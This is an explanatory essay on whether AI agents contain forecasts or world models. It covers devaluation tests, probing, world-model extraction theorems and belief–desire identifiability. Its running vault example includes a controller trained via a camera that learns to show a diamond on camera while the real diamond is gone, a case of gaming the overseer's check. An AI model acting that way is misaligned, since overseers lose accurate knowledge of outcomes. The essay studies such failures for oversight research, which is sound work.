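If a rat keeps pressing, the experimenter first has to check that it dislikes the food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports one such check. After a treatment that made the food nauseating, the rats pressed as much as before but visited the food tray less. When pressing produced the food again, rats that had not received a dopamine-blocking drug did press less. Even a habit weakens when each response brings something unpleasant, so the main test has to take place without food.

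A rat that avoids the food but still presses for it is not using a forecast of the food to decide whether to press. It may still have stored the information that pressing brings food, but that information counts as a forecast only if it plays a part in the choice. The test can therefore give good evidence that the rat is not forecasting, provided the rat could have registered the change in value.

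### Devaluation for networks

The vault controller can't register such a change. Suppose its owner announces that pictures of diamonds are now worthless. The controller's weights are frozen, it has no memory, and no sensor detects what the owner wants. In the next burglary it receives the same readings as before and lowers the panel with the same probability. It would do this even if it contained a detailed forecast of the picture, so its failure to adapt isn't evidence either way about whether it forecasts.

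Training could continue with the devalued picture alone, just as the rats met the food away from the lever, but the result would be hard to interpret. A policy-gradient update makes chosen actions more or less likely, and the controller chooses no action in an episode where the picture appears on its own. If it later lowered the panel less often, this might be a side effect of changes to shared weights, and if it didn't, the cause might be the learning rule rather than the lack of a forecast.

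Another remedy is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a stated goal as input. Engineers can give it a new goal without changing its weights. But if training covered every goal, the policy may have learned a separate habit for each.

Memory helps more, because a recurrent network carries activity from one moment to the next, so what happens early in an episode can change what it does later, even when its weights are frozen. In a 2018 paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on the two-step task, which neuroscientists had designed to separate planning from habit in people.

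In the two-step task, the agent chooses between two buttons. Suppose the left button leads to a red room 80% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, while the right button does the reverse. One room gives a reward more often than the other, and from time to time the rooms' reward rates swap without warning. If the agent presses left, lands in the blue room and gets a reward, an agent that repeats rewarded actions will press left again, but one that uses the probabilities will press right, because that button usually leads to the blue room. The network of Wang and colleagues showed the second pattern with its weights frozen.

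The result shows that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based. It is weaker evidence that the agent forecasts when it chooses. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan had pointed out in 2015 that an agent with enough practice at the task could make the same choices without predicting anything, by relying on sophisticated habits such as "if the blue room gave a reward, press right".

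Bush and colleagues changed the board while their recurrent agent was playing. In some levels a wall appeared across the obvious route, and in others a wall vanished and opened a better route. In the examples they give, the agent revised its plan. Because these changes were visible, the agent had to respond to a new layout but not to a new value for an old outcome.

Practice also doesn't seem to turn a network's plans into habits as easily as it does a rat's. Probes could read the Sokoban agent's plans slightly better at the end of training than after 50 million moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found more mixed results in another DRC. The benefit of waiting emerged within 70 million steps, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed extra time for those. Sokoban levels vary too much for any fixed response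 to solve them all, whereas the vault's burglaries all look the same and call for the same action. The controller's situation is therefore closer to the overtrained rat's.

### Running both checks on the vault controller

The owner would learn very little from probing the original controller. To train a probe for "the camera will show a diamond if the panel comes down", the engineers need some nights when this is true and others when it is false. In the original vault it is always true. If they secretly jam the panel, the sensor readings before the choice stay the same, so the network's activity does too, and no probe can distinguish the nights. Their best hope is that the controller is small enough to trace completely. If the only path runs straight from the burglary readings to the panel command, the controller does not forecast.

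For a larger controller, the engineers could train it where the panel fails for more than one reason. Suppose the panel jams on cold nights and also when its battery is low, and sensors report both. Suppose too that on quiet evenings the controller can call a mechanic, which earns a reward only if the panel would have jammed. The engineers could then take these steps:

1. Train a probe to predict jams from cold and warm nights with a full battery, then test it on warm nights with a low one. If it still works, the two warnings probably lead to a shared internal state. If it doesn't, the network may handle them through separate connections.
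2. Add the probe's direction for "jam" to the network's activity on a warm night with a full battery. If the state stands for a panel that will jam, the controller should close the door during a burglary and call the mechanic on a quiet evening. If the state only means "close the door", the controller should close the door both times.
3. Repeat the edit with random directions of the same size.

If the controller passes, it forecasts whether the panel will come down, but this would not be evidence that it forecasts anything about the diamond. The engineers could look for a trace of the pedestal's weight sensor by simulating burglaries with the diamond in place and with it away for cleaning, then probing for the difference. Such a trace would not be a forecast, because it would concern the present, but a reporter could still use it to tell the owner whether the diamond is there now.

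The behavioural check needs a controller with a memory and two actions that lead to different results. Suppose lowering the panel puts a diamond on camera, closing the door turns on a green light, and the result that earns a reward varies from night to night. Early in the evening, the engineers show the controller both results without letting it act, and reward only one of them. Then they simulate burglaries without any reward and compute the devaluation index from the controller's choices. A controller that always lowers the panel scores −1 when the diamond picture is worthless and +1 when the light is worthless, so its average is 0. A controller that always chooses the action leading to the valued result scores +1 in both cases.

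The controller could also get that score by following a learned rule, such as closing the door whenever the picture has gone unrewarded. So the engineers should sometimes swap the wires, so that the door produces the picture and the panel produces the light, and let the controller see this before they devalue either result. They should keep some combinations of wiring and value out of its training. If it chooses correctly in those too, it probably predicts the result of each action before it chooses. But this would only show how a new network with different weights works. If the engineers can't trace the controller already in the vault, its owner has only its choices as evidence of whether it forecasts.

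## Computing a forecast from the agent's choices

The vault controller's choices reveal little, because it responds to the same burglary in the same way every time. An agent that can pursue many goals reveals more. If it chooses one goal at some odds and another at different odds, the point where it switches shows what the odds are. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *General agents contain world models* to prove that anyone can compute a world model from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent, even if its training included no predictor. They suggest that overseers could use such a model to check an agent that knows its environment better than they do, the situation that worried ARC.

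### Does competent action need a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at the door instead of relying on a stored map, which may be out of date. On this view, intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perceiving and acting, without an explicit representation of the world. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of model-free agents has largely supported Brooks's view.

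Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, had claimed nearly the opposite. A regulator, for them, is anything that responds to events in a system so as to control the outcome, as a cow's brain does with the temperature of its blood. They measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is 0 if the same outcome always follows and rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulators are those with the lowest entropy.

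Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Taking the action with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less varied and lower their entropy, so this regulator isn't optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and always taking the same one of them wouldn't change the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed action for each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

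This is a very weak sense of "model". A function can be constant, so a controller that lowered the panel every evening, whatever its sensors registered, would count as a model of the vault. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a controller that lost the diamond every night would score as well as one that never lost it. The theorem also covers only the *simplest* optimal regulators. If the vault had two identical panels, a controller that chose between them by coin toss would do just as well, but its actions would not be a function of the vault's state. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex.

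The slogan has been more influential than the proof justifies. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the original paper has been cited over 1,700 times. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues keep the definition used so far and add a limit on the error in the estimated transition probabilities. A controller that always lowers the panel does not meet this definition just by being consistent.

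### An agent with many goals

The theorem is about goal-conditioned policies. Richens and colleagues build the goals from simple conditions that the agent has to meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several conditions in order and can offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer, so its choice carries information about how difficult the repair is. The *depth* of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

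The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability).

With δ = 0.5, for example, an agent must have at least a 30% chance of achieving any goal that the best agent would achieve 60% of the time.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state and never chooses at random. They assume nothing about its training or architecture.

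A planner computes a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues instead infer the model from a policy and a goal. Because they specify the goal, they don't have to infer both the agent's goal and its expectations from the same choices. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's representation theorem, fit beliefs and desires to any sufficiently consistent set of choices. But one could fit beliefs to a policy that acts at random, and those beliefs would reflect nothing about its environment. Richens and colleagues rule this out by requiring the agent to succeed in the real environment.

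### Finding the switch

Suppose engineers build a practice vault with a goal-conditioned controller. Guards put the diamond back after every burglary, so no theft is permanent. We want to know how likely the diamond is to survive a burglary if the controller closes the door. The true probability is 0.8, but we can see only the controller's choices.

We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

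- *At most k:* close the door now. Then, out of the next 50 burglaries in which it closes the door, keep the diamond at most k times.
- *More than k:* lower the panel now. Then, out of the next 50 burglaries in which it closes the door, keep the diamond more than k times.

The opening move has no effect on the later burglaries. It only commits the controller to one alternative, and so shows us which one it is going for. After that, the result is up to chance, because the controller has to close the door each time and the door either holds or fails. The number of times the diamond survives follows a binomial distribution with 50 tries and a probability of 0.8:

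| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 28.9% | 71.1% | lower the panel |
| 39 | 41.6% | 58.4% | lower the panel |
| 40 | 55.6% | 44.4% | close the door |
| 41 | 69.3% | 30.7% | close the door |

An optimal controller switches at k = 40, which gives an estimate of 40/50 = 0.8. The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, which gives 0.79. A binary search would find the switch in about six queries, faster than raising k one step at a time. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

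A less competent controller may switch too early or too late. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may go for an alternative that is half as likely as the other, but no less likely than that. Theorem 1 limits the resulting error. If P̂ is the estimate, P the true probability and n the maximum depth of the goals, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Fifty tries require a depth of 101, because each try has two conditions (close the door during a burglary, then have or lose the diamond) and the opening move adds one more. For the door, the limits work out as follows:

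| Failure rate | Where the switch can fall | Estimate (k/50) | Theorem's limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 39 to 41 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.080 |
| 0.9 | 36 to 44 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.179 |

In this case the estimates are better than the theorem guarantees. Even the choices of a controller that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one are enough to estimate roughly how reliable the door is. For any failure rate below 1, the theorem's limit on the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to a general agent, since any agent that can complete many kinds of long tasks must have learned an accurate world model.

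The limit is zero for events that always or never happen, because an agent with a failure rate below 1 never chooses an impossible alternative. One could therefore infer without error, from a competent agent's choices, that the lowered panel always covers the lens.

The probabilities of rare events are much harder to recover. Suppose that closing the door jams the lock once in a thousand burglaries. The chance of no jam in 50 tries is 95%, so an optimal controller chooses "at most 0 jams", just as it would if the lock never jammed. Its choice changes only at 693 tries, when at least one jam becomes more likely than not. Detecting the jams therefore requires goals with a depth of 1,387. An agent can thus be very good at shorter tasks without having learned about rare accidents, which may be what its owner cares about most.

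### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For the vault, the controller would choose between 50 successes in a row and k failures in a row. If the door holds 80% of the time, 50 successes in a row are less likely than 6 failures in a row but more likely than 7, so an optimal controller switches to the successes at k = 7. The algorithm then solves P⁵⁰ = (1 − P)^6.5, which gives 0.81.

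Their test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of different depths. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
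| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals however much experience they had, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, because the better-trained agents did well on average. Using deeper goals stopped improving accuracy beyond a certain point, probably because the remaining error came from the agents' own mistakes, which more precise queries expose but don't correct.

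These agents were model-based, however. Each learned a model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The algorithm had no access to these models, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model from behaviour. Only the proof supports the claim that model-free agents must have one too. Richens and colleagues propose trying the method on existing agents that follow new instructions written in the same logical notation as these goals.

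### When the agent handles only immediate goals

The proof depends on goals with several steps. Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal only for immediate goals, which the next state either satisfies or doesn't. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent's choices don't provide a useful bound on any transition probability.

Suppose a controller closes the door whenever its goal is to have the diamond there at the next step. To be optimal, it only has to pick the action with the best chance. It would make the same choice if the door saved the diamond 80% of the time and the panel never, or if the door saved it 3% of the time and the panel 2%. For the proof, Richens and colleagues imagine an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are, so any observed choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

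An immediate goal only makes the agent compare one action with another. Long goals get around this limit because they turn a probability into a count, and whoever states the goal can pick the number that the agent has to compare with that count.

That comparison is still useful. If a controller that is optimal at immediate goals closes the door when given the goal of keeping the diamond, then closing the door is at least as likely to keep the diamond as lowering the panel is. The owner of the original vault would be glad to know even that, but she could learn it only from a controller that accepts goals about the diamond.

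### Randomness, hidden states and changed surroundings

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. If the agent may choose at random, the theorem applies only when its failure rate is below 0.5. The chances of "at most k" and "more than k" always add up to 1, so an agent that picks between them by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time, whatever k is. Its failure rate is never above 0.5, yet no forecast can be computed from its choices.

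Below 0.5, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative once the gap is large enough. For m tries, the error is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L / (3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With 50 tries of the vault's door, this limit is 0.096 for a failure rate of 0 and 0.151 for a failure rate of 0.4. For an agent that never chooses at random, the limits are 0.057 and 0.073.

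Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals. The goal "at most k or more than k out of 50", written out in full, covers every possible order of successes and failures, more than a quadrillion in all. Goals that offer just two sequences, like the runs of luck in the experiments, are enough. For an optimal agent that never chooses at random, the error still shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

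The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, a strange consequence that Cifuentes acknowledges. Such a controller can't detect a burglary, but if it keeps acting at random, it will eventually close the door during one, and the goals have no deadline. It only needs to get its first action right, and it could achieve its goal without being able to tell that it had. This works only because the goals refer to the actual state of the environment. If they referred to the agent's observations, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without having learned any of the probabilities.

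*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about changes in the environment rather than the goal. An agent that can adapt to a large enough set of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact.

Adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed one. Suppose a green lamp always lights up at the moment a vault's door locks. The transition probabilities show that the two events go together, but not whether the lock switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit triggers the lock. As long as nobody alters the vault, a controller can pursue any goal without knowing which is true. If someone might remove the bulb, the controller needs to know whether the door would still lock.

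### Returns from action probabilities

A policy's probabilities can reveal something that its choices alone do not. Some training methods add a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied, and a number called the *temperature*, τ, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(return/τ). If we take the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities, we get

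log( π(panel) / π(door) ) = ( return of panel − return of door ) / τ.

The vault controller, if trained this way at a temperature of 0.1, would lower the panel in about 88% of burglaries and close the door in the other 12%. The natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, and multiplying it by the temperature gives 0.2, the difference between the panel's return of 1 and the door's return of 0.8. The calculation requires the right temperature, since assuming 0.2 instead of 0.1 would give a difference of 0.4.

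The owner could thus recover part of what a critic would have learned, even if the engineers never trained one. But like a critic's estimates, the difference measures only reward. It would also be 0.2 if the door never failed and closing it reduced the reward by 0.2.

The result would be more useful if the reward depended on the diamond. For a controller trained to earn 1 when the diamond survives and 0 when it doesn't, the same calculation would give 0.8, the difference between the diamond's chances of survival with the door and with the panel. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because it is about agents that always take the best action, and their choices don't show how much better that action is.

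### The agent's knowledge or the work of extraction

One could object that the agent in these examples merely acts, and that the algorithm does the forecasting.

The algorithm is the same for every agent and every environment, and its only source of information about how the environment works is the policy. If the door held 60% of the time instead of 80%, an optimal controller would switch at 30 instead of 40, and the algorithm would return a different number. A probe, by contrast, also draws on the labels in its training examples. The extraction takes only about six queries for each probability, so the model is accessible, unlike the contents of the guard's encrypted note. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, the algorithm returns that mistaken model, much as an honest report of the agent's beliefs would.

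But a controller could pass the same test with only a table that lists an opening move for each k from 0 to 50, and a rule to close the door in every burglary after that. The entry for 39 is "lower the panel", and the entry for 40 is "close the door". This controller would be optimal at all the goals we used, so the algorithm would return about 0.8. Yet each entry is an independent action tendency, and nothing in the table stands for 0.8. Somebody has to compare the entries to get that number, so by the definition used so far the table contains no forecast. The table is also consistent with Brooks's position, since he denied only that an agent needs explicit representations.

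Defenders of the theorem can answer that no real agent could work like this, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no table could hold an entry for each, and a network that succeeds at goals that weren't in its training must be reusing something. This is plausible, but it is an argument about how networks generalise, not part of the proof. For each probability, the proof requires competence at only about as many goals as there are tries. Finding out whether a network reuses an internal estimate would require looking for the estimate and editing it, as Bush and colleagues did with plans in Sokoban. Richens and colleagues worry that such experiments are circular, since they think that expecting an agent to adapt to an edit already assumes that it has a causal model. The worry seems overstated here, because Bush and colleagues made the edits and watched what the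 agent did, so they didn't have to assume that it would adapt.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever an agent keeps a system within some desired range, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as new input arrives. The interpretation depends partly on the observer, who chooses the desired range, so another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Virgo and colleagues say the patterns that make an interpretation possible are still real properties of the machine. The resulting model may be trivial, which is how they explain simple machines that seem to do well without one.

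Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. This caution seems right. The theorem also covers the table, which contains the information but not the forecast, so it can't show that an agent has more than the information. That might still be enough for the owner of a vault. If she could compute from a controller's choices that the diamond will be gone, she wouldn't need to find a state inside the controller that represents the loss.

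### Why the vault controller falls outside the theorem

She can't do this with her current controller. It takes no goal as input, so she can't give it the alternatives that the algorithm needs.

The controller would also lower the panel in the vault with the steel shutter, where the diamond is safe. Any method that takes only the policy as input must therefore return the same answer for both vaults. If it gives a definite answer about the diamond, it is wrong in one of them. Assuming that training made the controller optimal, the owner can infer at most that lowering the panel puts a diamond on camera at least as often as closing the door does.

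The engineers could train a new controller on many goals, including goals about the diamond. But they would have to reward it for achieving them, and the result depends on how they check whether it did. If they use the camera, the controller learns to treat a diamond on camera as success. When they offer it a choice between "the diamond is there at most k times out of 50 after lowering the panel" and "more than k times", it chooses "more than k" for every k below 50. The algorithm then returns a probability of 1 that the diamond is there, even though it is always gone.

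This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a controller fails at goals about the real diamond and so doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. But the engineers couldn't detect that failure from the camera. To know that the extracted model was right about the diamond, they would need another way to check the diamond, at least during training.

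## When the choices fit more than one forecast

An agent's choices depend on its goal as well as its forecast, so several forecasts may fit the same behaviour when observers don't know the goal. Richens and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agent its goal. The vault's owner can't do that with her controller, and neither can anyone who only watches an agent.

### Belief or desire

Suppose an agent chooses between two tickets. One wins a prize if it rains tomorrow, and the other wins a different prize if it stays dry. The agent takes the rain ticket. It may give rain an 80% chance and value the prizes equally, or it may give rain a 40% chance and value the rain prize twice as much as the other. In the second case, the rain ticket is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the dry ticket is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the agent takes the rain ticket even though it expects a dry day.

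Changing the stakes reveals more. The agent takes the rain ticket whenever

p/(1 − p) × (value of rain prize / value of dry prize) > 1,

where p is its probability of rain. For the agent that thinks rain 80% likely, the left side is 4 × 1 = 4. For the other it is 0.67 × 2, or about 1.33. If the dry ticket starts to pay two copies of its prize, worth twice as much as one, the second agent switches to it and the first does not.

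But the switching point gives only the product of the odds of rain and the relative value of the rain prize. An agent that thinks rain is two-thirds likely, which is odds of 2 to 1, and values the rain prize twice as much has a product of 2 × 2 = 4. An agent that thinks rain is 80% likely and values the prizes equally also has a product of 4, so the two will always choose the same ticket, however many copies of its prize either ticket pays. Swapping the prizes distinguishes them, because the agent at 80% still prefers to bet on rain while the other becomes indifferent.

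Even this works only if the extra value belongs to the prize. If the agent values *any* prize twice as much on a rainy day, because rain stops it from earning anything else, the extra value stays with the rain when the prizes move, and no bet on the weather can distinguish the two agents. Savage's theorem rules out this case by assuming that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which event occurs.

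End-to-end training can also remove the difference between forecasts from the network itself. For example, one betting agent might be trained in a town where it rains on 80% of days and both prizes earn the same reward, and another in a town where it rains on two days in three and the rain prize earns double. In both towns, the best policy is to multiply the number of rain prizes by 4 and take the rain ticket if the result exceeds the number of dry prizes. A network can do this by storing only the number 4, which doesn't show how much of it came from the weather and how much from the reward.

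Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a human example in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want money and expect to win the hand, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Armstrong grants that the uncertainty doesn't really last outside this narrow situation. If Alice saw from Bob's cards that she was beaten and called anyway, wanting money would be a poor explanation.

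### Agents of unknown rationality

These examples assume that agents choose whatever they value most. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent's policy π into a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

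Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. To prove it, take a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Other strange pairs are just as easy to construct. All of these fit the vault controller:

- It wants nothing, and its planner lowers the panel in burglaries regardless.
- It wants only to perform the actions it does perform, and it takes whatever it wants most at each moment.
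- It wants to avoid exactly those actions, and it always does what it wants least.

People usually try to rule out such inventions with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the agent's policy, so no pair that fits the agent can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs above add only a few lines to a program for the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

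Reversing both parts of a pair also leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the pair's description. So simplicity can't distinguish a patient who wants to be well and is fairly sensible about it from one who wants to be ill and is bad at it. This could be a problem for a machine that tries to serve people by working out what they want. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function that fits their behaviour and under which the machine falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

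Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the strange alternatives. They point to how complicated human biases are, citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The conjecture may be wrong, because if a person's behaviour does come from a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, which would make the true pair about as simple as the strange ones. Even then, the observer would need a reason other than simplicity to choose the true pair. In practice, people agree a fair amount when they judge one another's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by shared assumptions about what counts as rational.

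Armstrong extended the point to beliefs in a comment on *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019). He wrote that when an agent isn't perfectly rational, "our interpretation determines what the agent believes". He gave no separate proof, but the reversal works for forecasts too. Suppose the vault controller forecasts that the camera will show an empty pedestal after the panel is lowered, and will usually show a diamond after the door is closed. If the controller picks the action with the worst forecast, it lowers the panel.

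That sounds absurd for a controller trained to earn reward, but such a controller would earn as much as a sensible one. To rule it out, we would have to examine the network or adopt a convention of treating an agent that reliably succeeds as one that is trying to succeed.

### Predicting the agent somewhere new

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, adopt a strong version of that convention. Their agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and observers can see the utility. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for whatever follows each decision in the training environment. The model describes the agent's behaviour mathematically, and they don't claim that the network is built that way. They ask what someone with complete data from training can infer about the agent's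 decisions in a new setting.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1, so on average the AI does best to prescribe treatment 1. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the training patients had. Two models fit all the training data but disagree about these new patients:

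| Setting | Do well on treatment 0 | Do well on treatment 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, according to both models | 40% | 60% | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, according to model A | 20% | 80% | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, according to model B | 80% | 40% | treatment 0 |

The models differ only over patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed. Nobody saw during training what the treatments do to such patients, so an observer who knows everything the AI did in training can't say which treatment it will now prescribe.

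Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. If the agent has no further information about the individual case, and z is the condition that now holds for everyone, the observer can rule out decision d* if some alternative d satisfies

P(success and z, given d) > P(success and z, given d*) + P(not z, given d*).

This assumes the worst about d and the best about d* by counting everyone who was outside condition z in training as a failure for d and a success for d*. For treatment 1 against treatment 0, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The AI may believe that treatment 1 is anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0.

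The same calculation applies to the vault whose panel jams on cold nights. Suppose the engineers install a heater that keeps the vault warm every night, and a grounded agent, knowing only this, has to decide what to do in a burglary. If a share w of training nights was warm, the observer can be sure that the agent will lower the panel only if w > 0.8w + (1 − w), which means more than five training nights in six were warm. If only half were warm, the agent might believe that the jams are caused by damp, which accompanies the cold, and that a heater won't prevent them.

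Experience in several environments can narrow the range of possible forecasts, because the observer sees more of what the agent has had to get right. But if the agent learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

Even in the training environment, the agent's choices leave some of its beliefs undetermined. Under one notion of fairness, a decision is fair if the person would have had the same outcome had they belonged to a different group. If outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1, the range of differences the agent might believe in between these two outcomes always has a width of 1 and includes 0. So its behaviour can never show that it considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair. Beliefs about harm are only slightly better constrained. The medical AI might believe that anywhere from 0%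 to 40% of all patients would do badly on treatment 1 but well on treatment 0.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's real goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if the real goal could be anything, the agent's past behaviour puts no limit on what it might prefer in a new setting. If the real goal is known to agree with the observed one to some degree, past behaviour does set limits, but weaker ones. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, and when a patient is well by the doctors' measure, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. It might then believe that treatment 1 is up to 64 points worse, instead of up to 40.

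### Choices that fit no forecast

In the cases so far, at least one coherent forecast fitted the agent's choices, but sometimes none does. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. When asked for a route between two places, the networks gave legal turns nearly 100% of the time, which might suggest that they had learned the street map.

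Vafa and colleagues checked this by comparing different routes to the same corner. The same streets lead on from a corner however a taxi got there, so a network with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after each route, but theirs often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some with physically impossible directions and some that would have to pass over other streets. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of successful trips from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random drives was much less affected by detours than those trained on efficient routes, perhaps because random drives show more of the ways streets connect.

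A follow-up by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), describes a similar failure in a network trained on the orbits of planets. The network predicted the orbits well, but when the researchers trained it further to output the forces between bodies, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

The taxi network may place different streets east of the same corner, depending on how the taxi got there. Averaging over many routes would produce a single map, but we would be the ones constructing it, and no single map would explain the network's turns. Although these networks learned from recorded sequences instead of from reward, reward training could leave similar inconsistencies, since it too checks only whether the actions succeed.

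A goal-conditioned controller could be inconsistent in a milder way. Suppose the practice vault's controller switches at 40 when its goal covers 50 burglaries, which implies that the door holds 80% of the time. When its goal covers 20, it switches at 14, which implies 70%. The theorem about competent agents limits how far apart such estimates can be, but it doesn't require both to come from a single probability.

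### What settles the answer

When someone asks what an agent expects, its behaviour may settle the answer, or only its internals may, or nothing may. The betting agents show the difference:

| What settles it | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | All forecasts that fit the choices, given what we know about the agent's goal, agree on the answer | An agent that we know values both prizes equally, whatever the weather, and switches tickets at 4 |
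| Only the internals | Different forecasts fit every choice, but the network computes one of them and uses it | A network that stores a chance of rain and the values of the prizes separately |
| Nothing | Different forecasts fit and the network computes none of them, or no forecast fits | A network that stores only the number 4 |

The investigator can start by listing the forecasts that fit the agent's choices, then look for a situation in which those forecasts lead to different choices. Swapping the prizes creates such a situation for some of the betting agents. Assumptions about the agent's goal and competence have to come from a source other than its choices, such as its training record, and the answer is only as reliable as those assumptions.

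If no such situation exists, or nobody can arrange one, the investigator has to look inside the network. In a network that stores the chance and the values separately, editing either could change the bet in the same way, so an edit alone won't identify which is the forecast. It helps to check what each number responds to. The chance of rain should change with the barometer, and the value of a prize should change with what the prize is. This check still assumes a view of what a belief does, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument partly applies. But that view is much less arbitrary than a free choice among all the forecasts that fit.

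Showing that nothing settles the answer is harder, because a failed search may only have missed the forecast. The investigator needs either a complete trace of how the network reaches its choice or evidence like that from the taxi network, where no single map fits all the choices. Without either, the investigator can conclude only that the internals might settle the answer and that nobody has found out whether they do.

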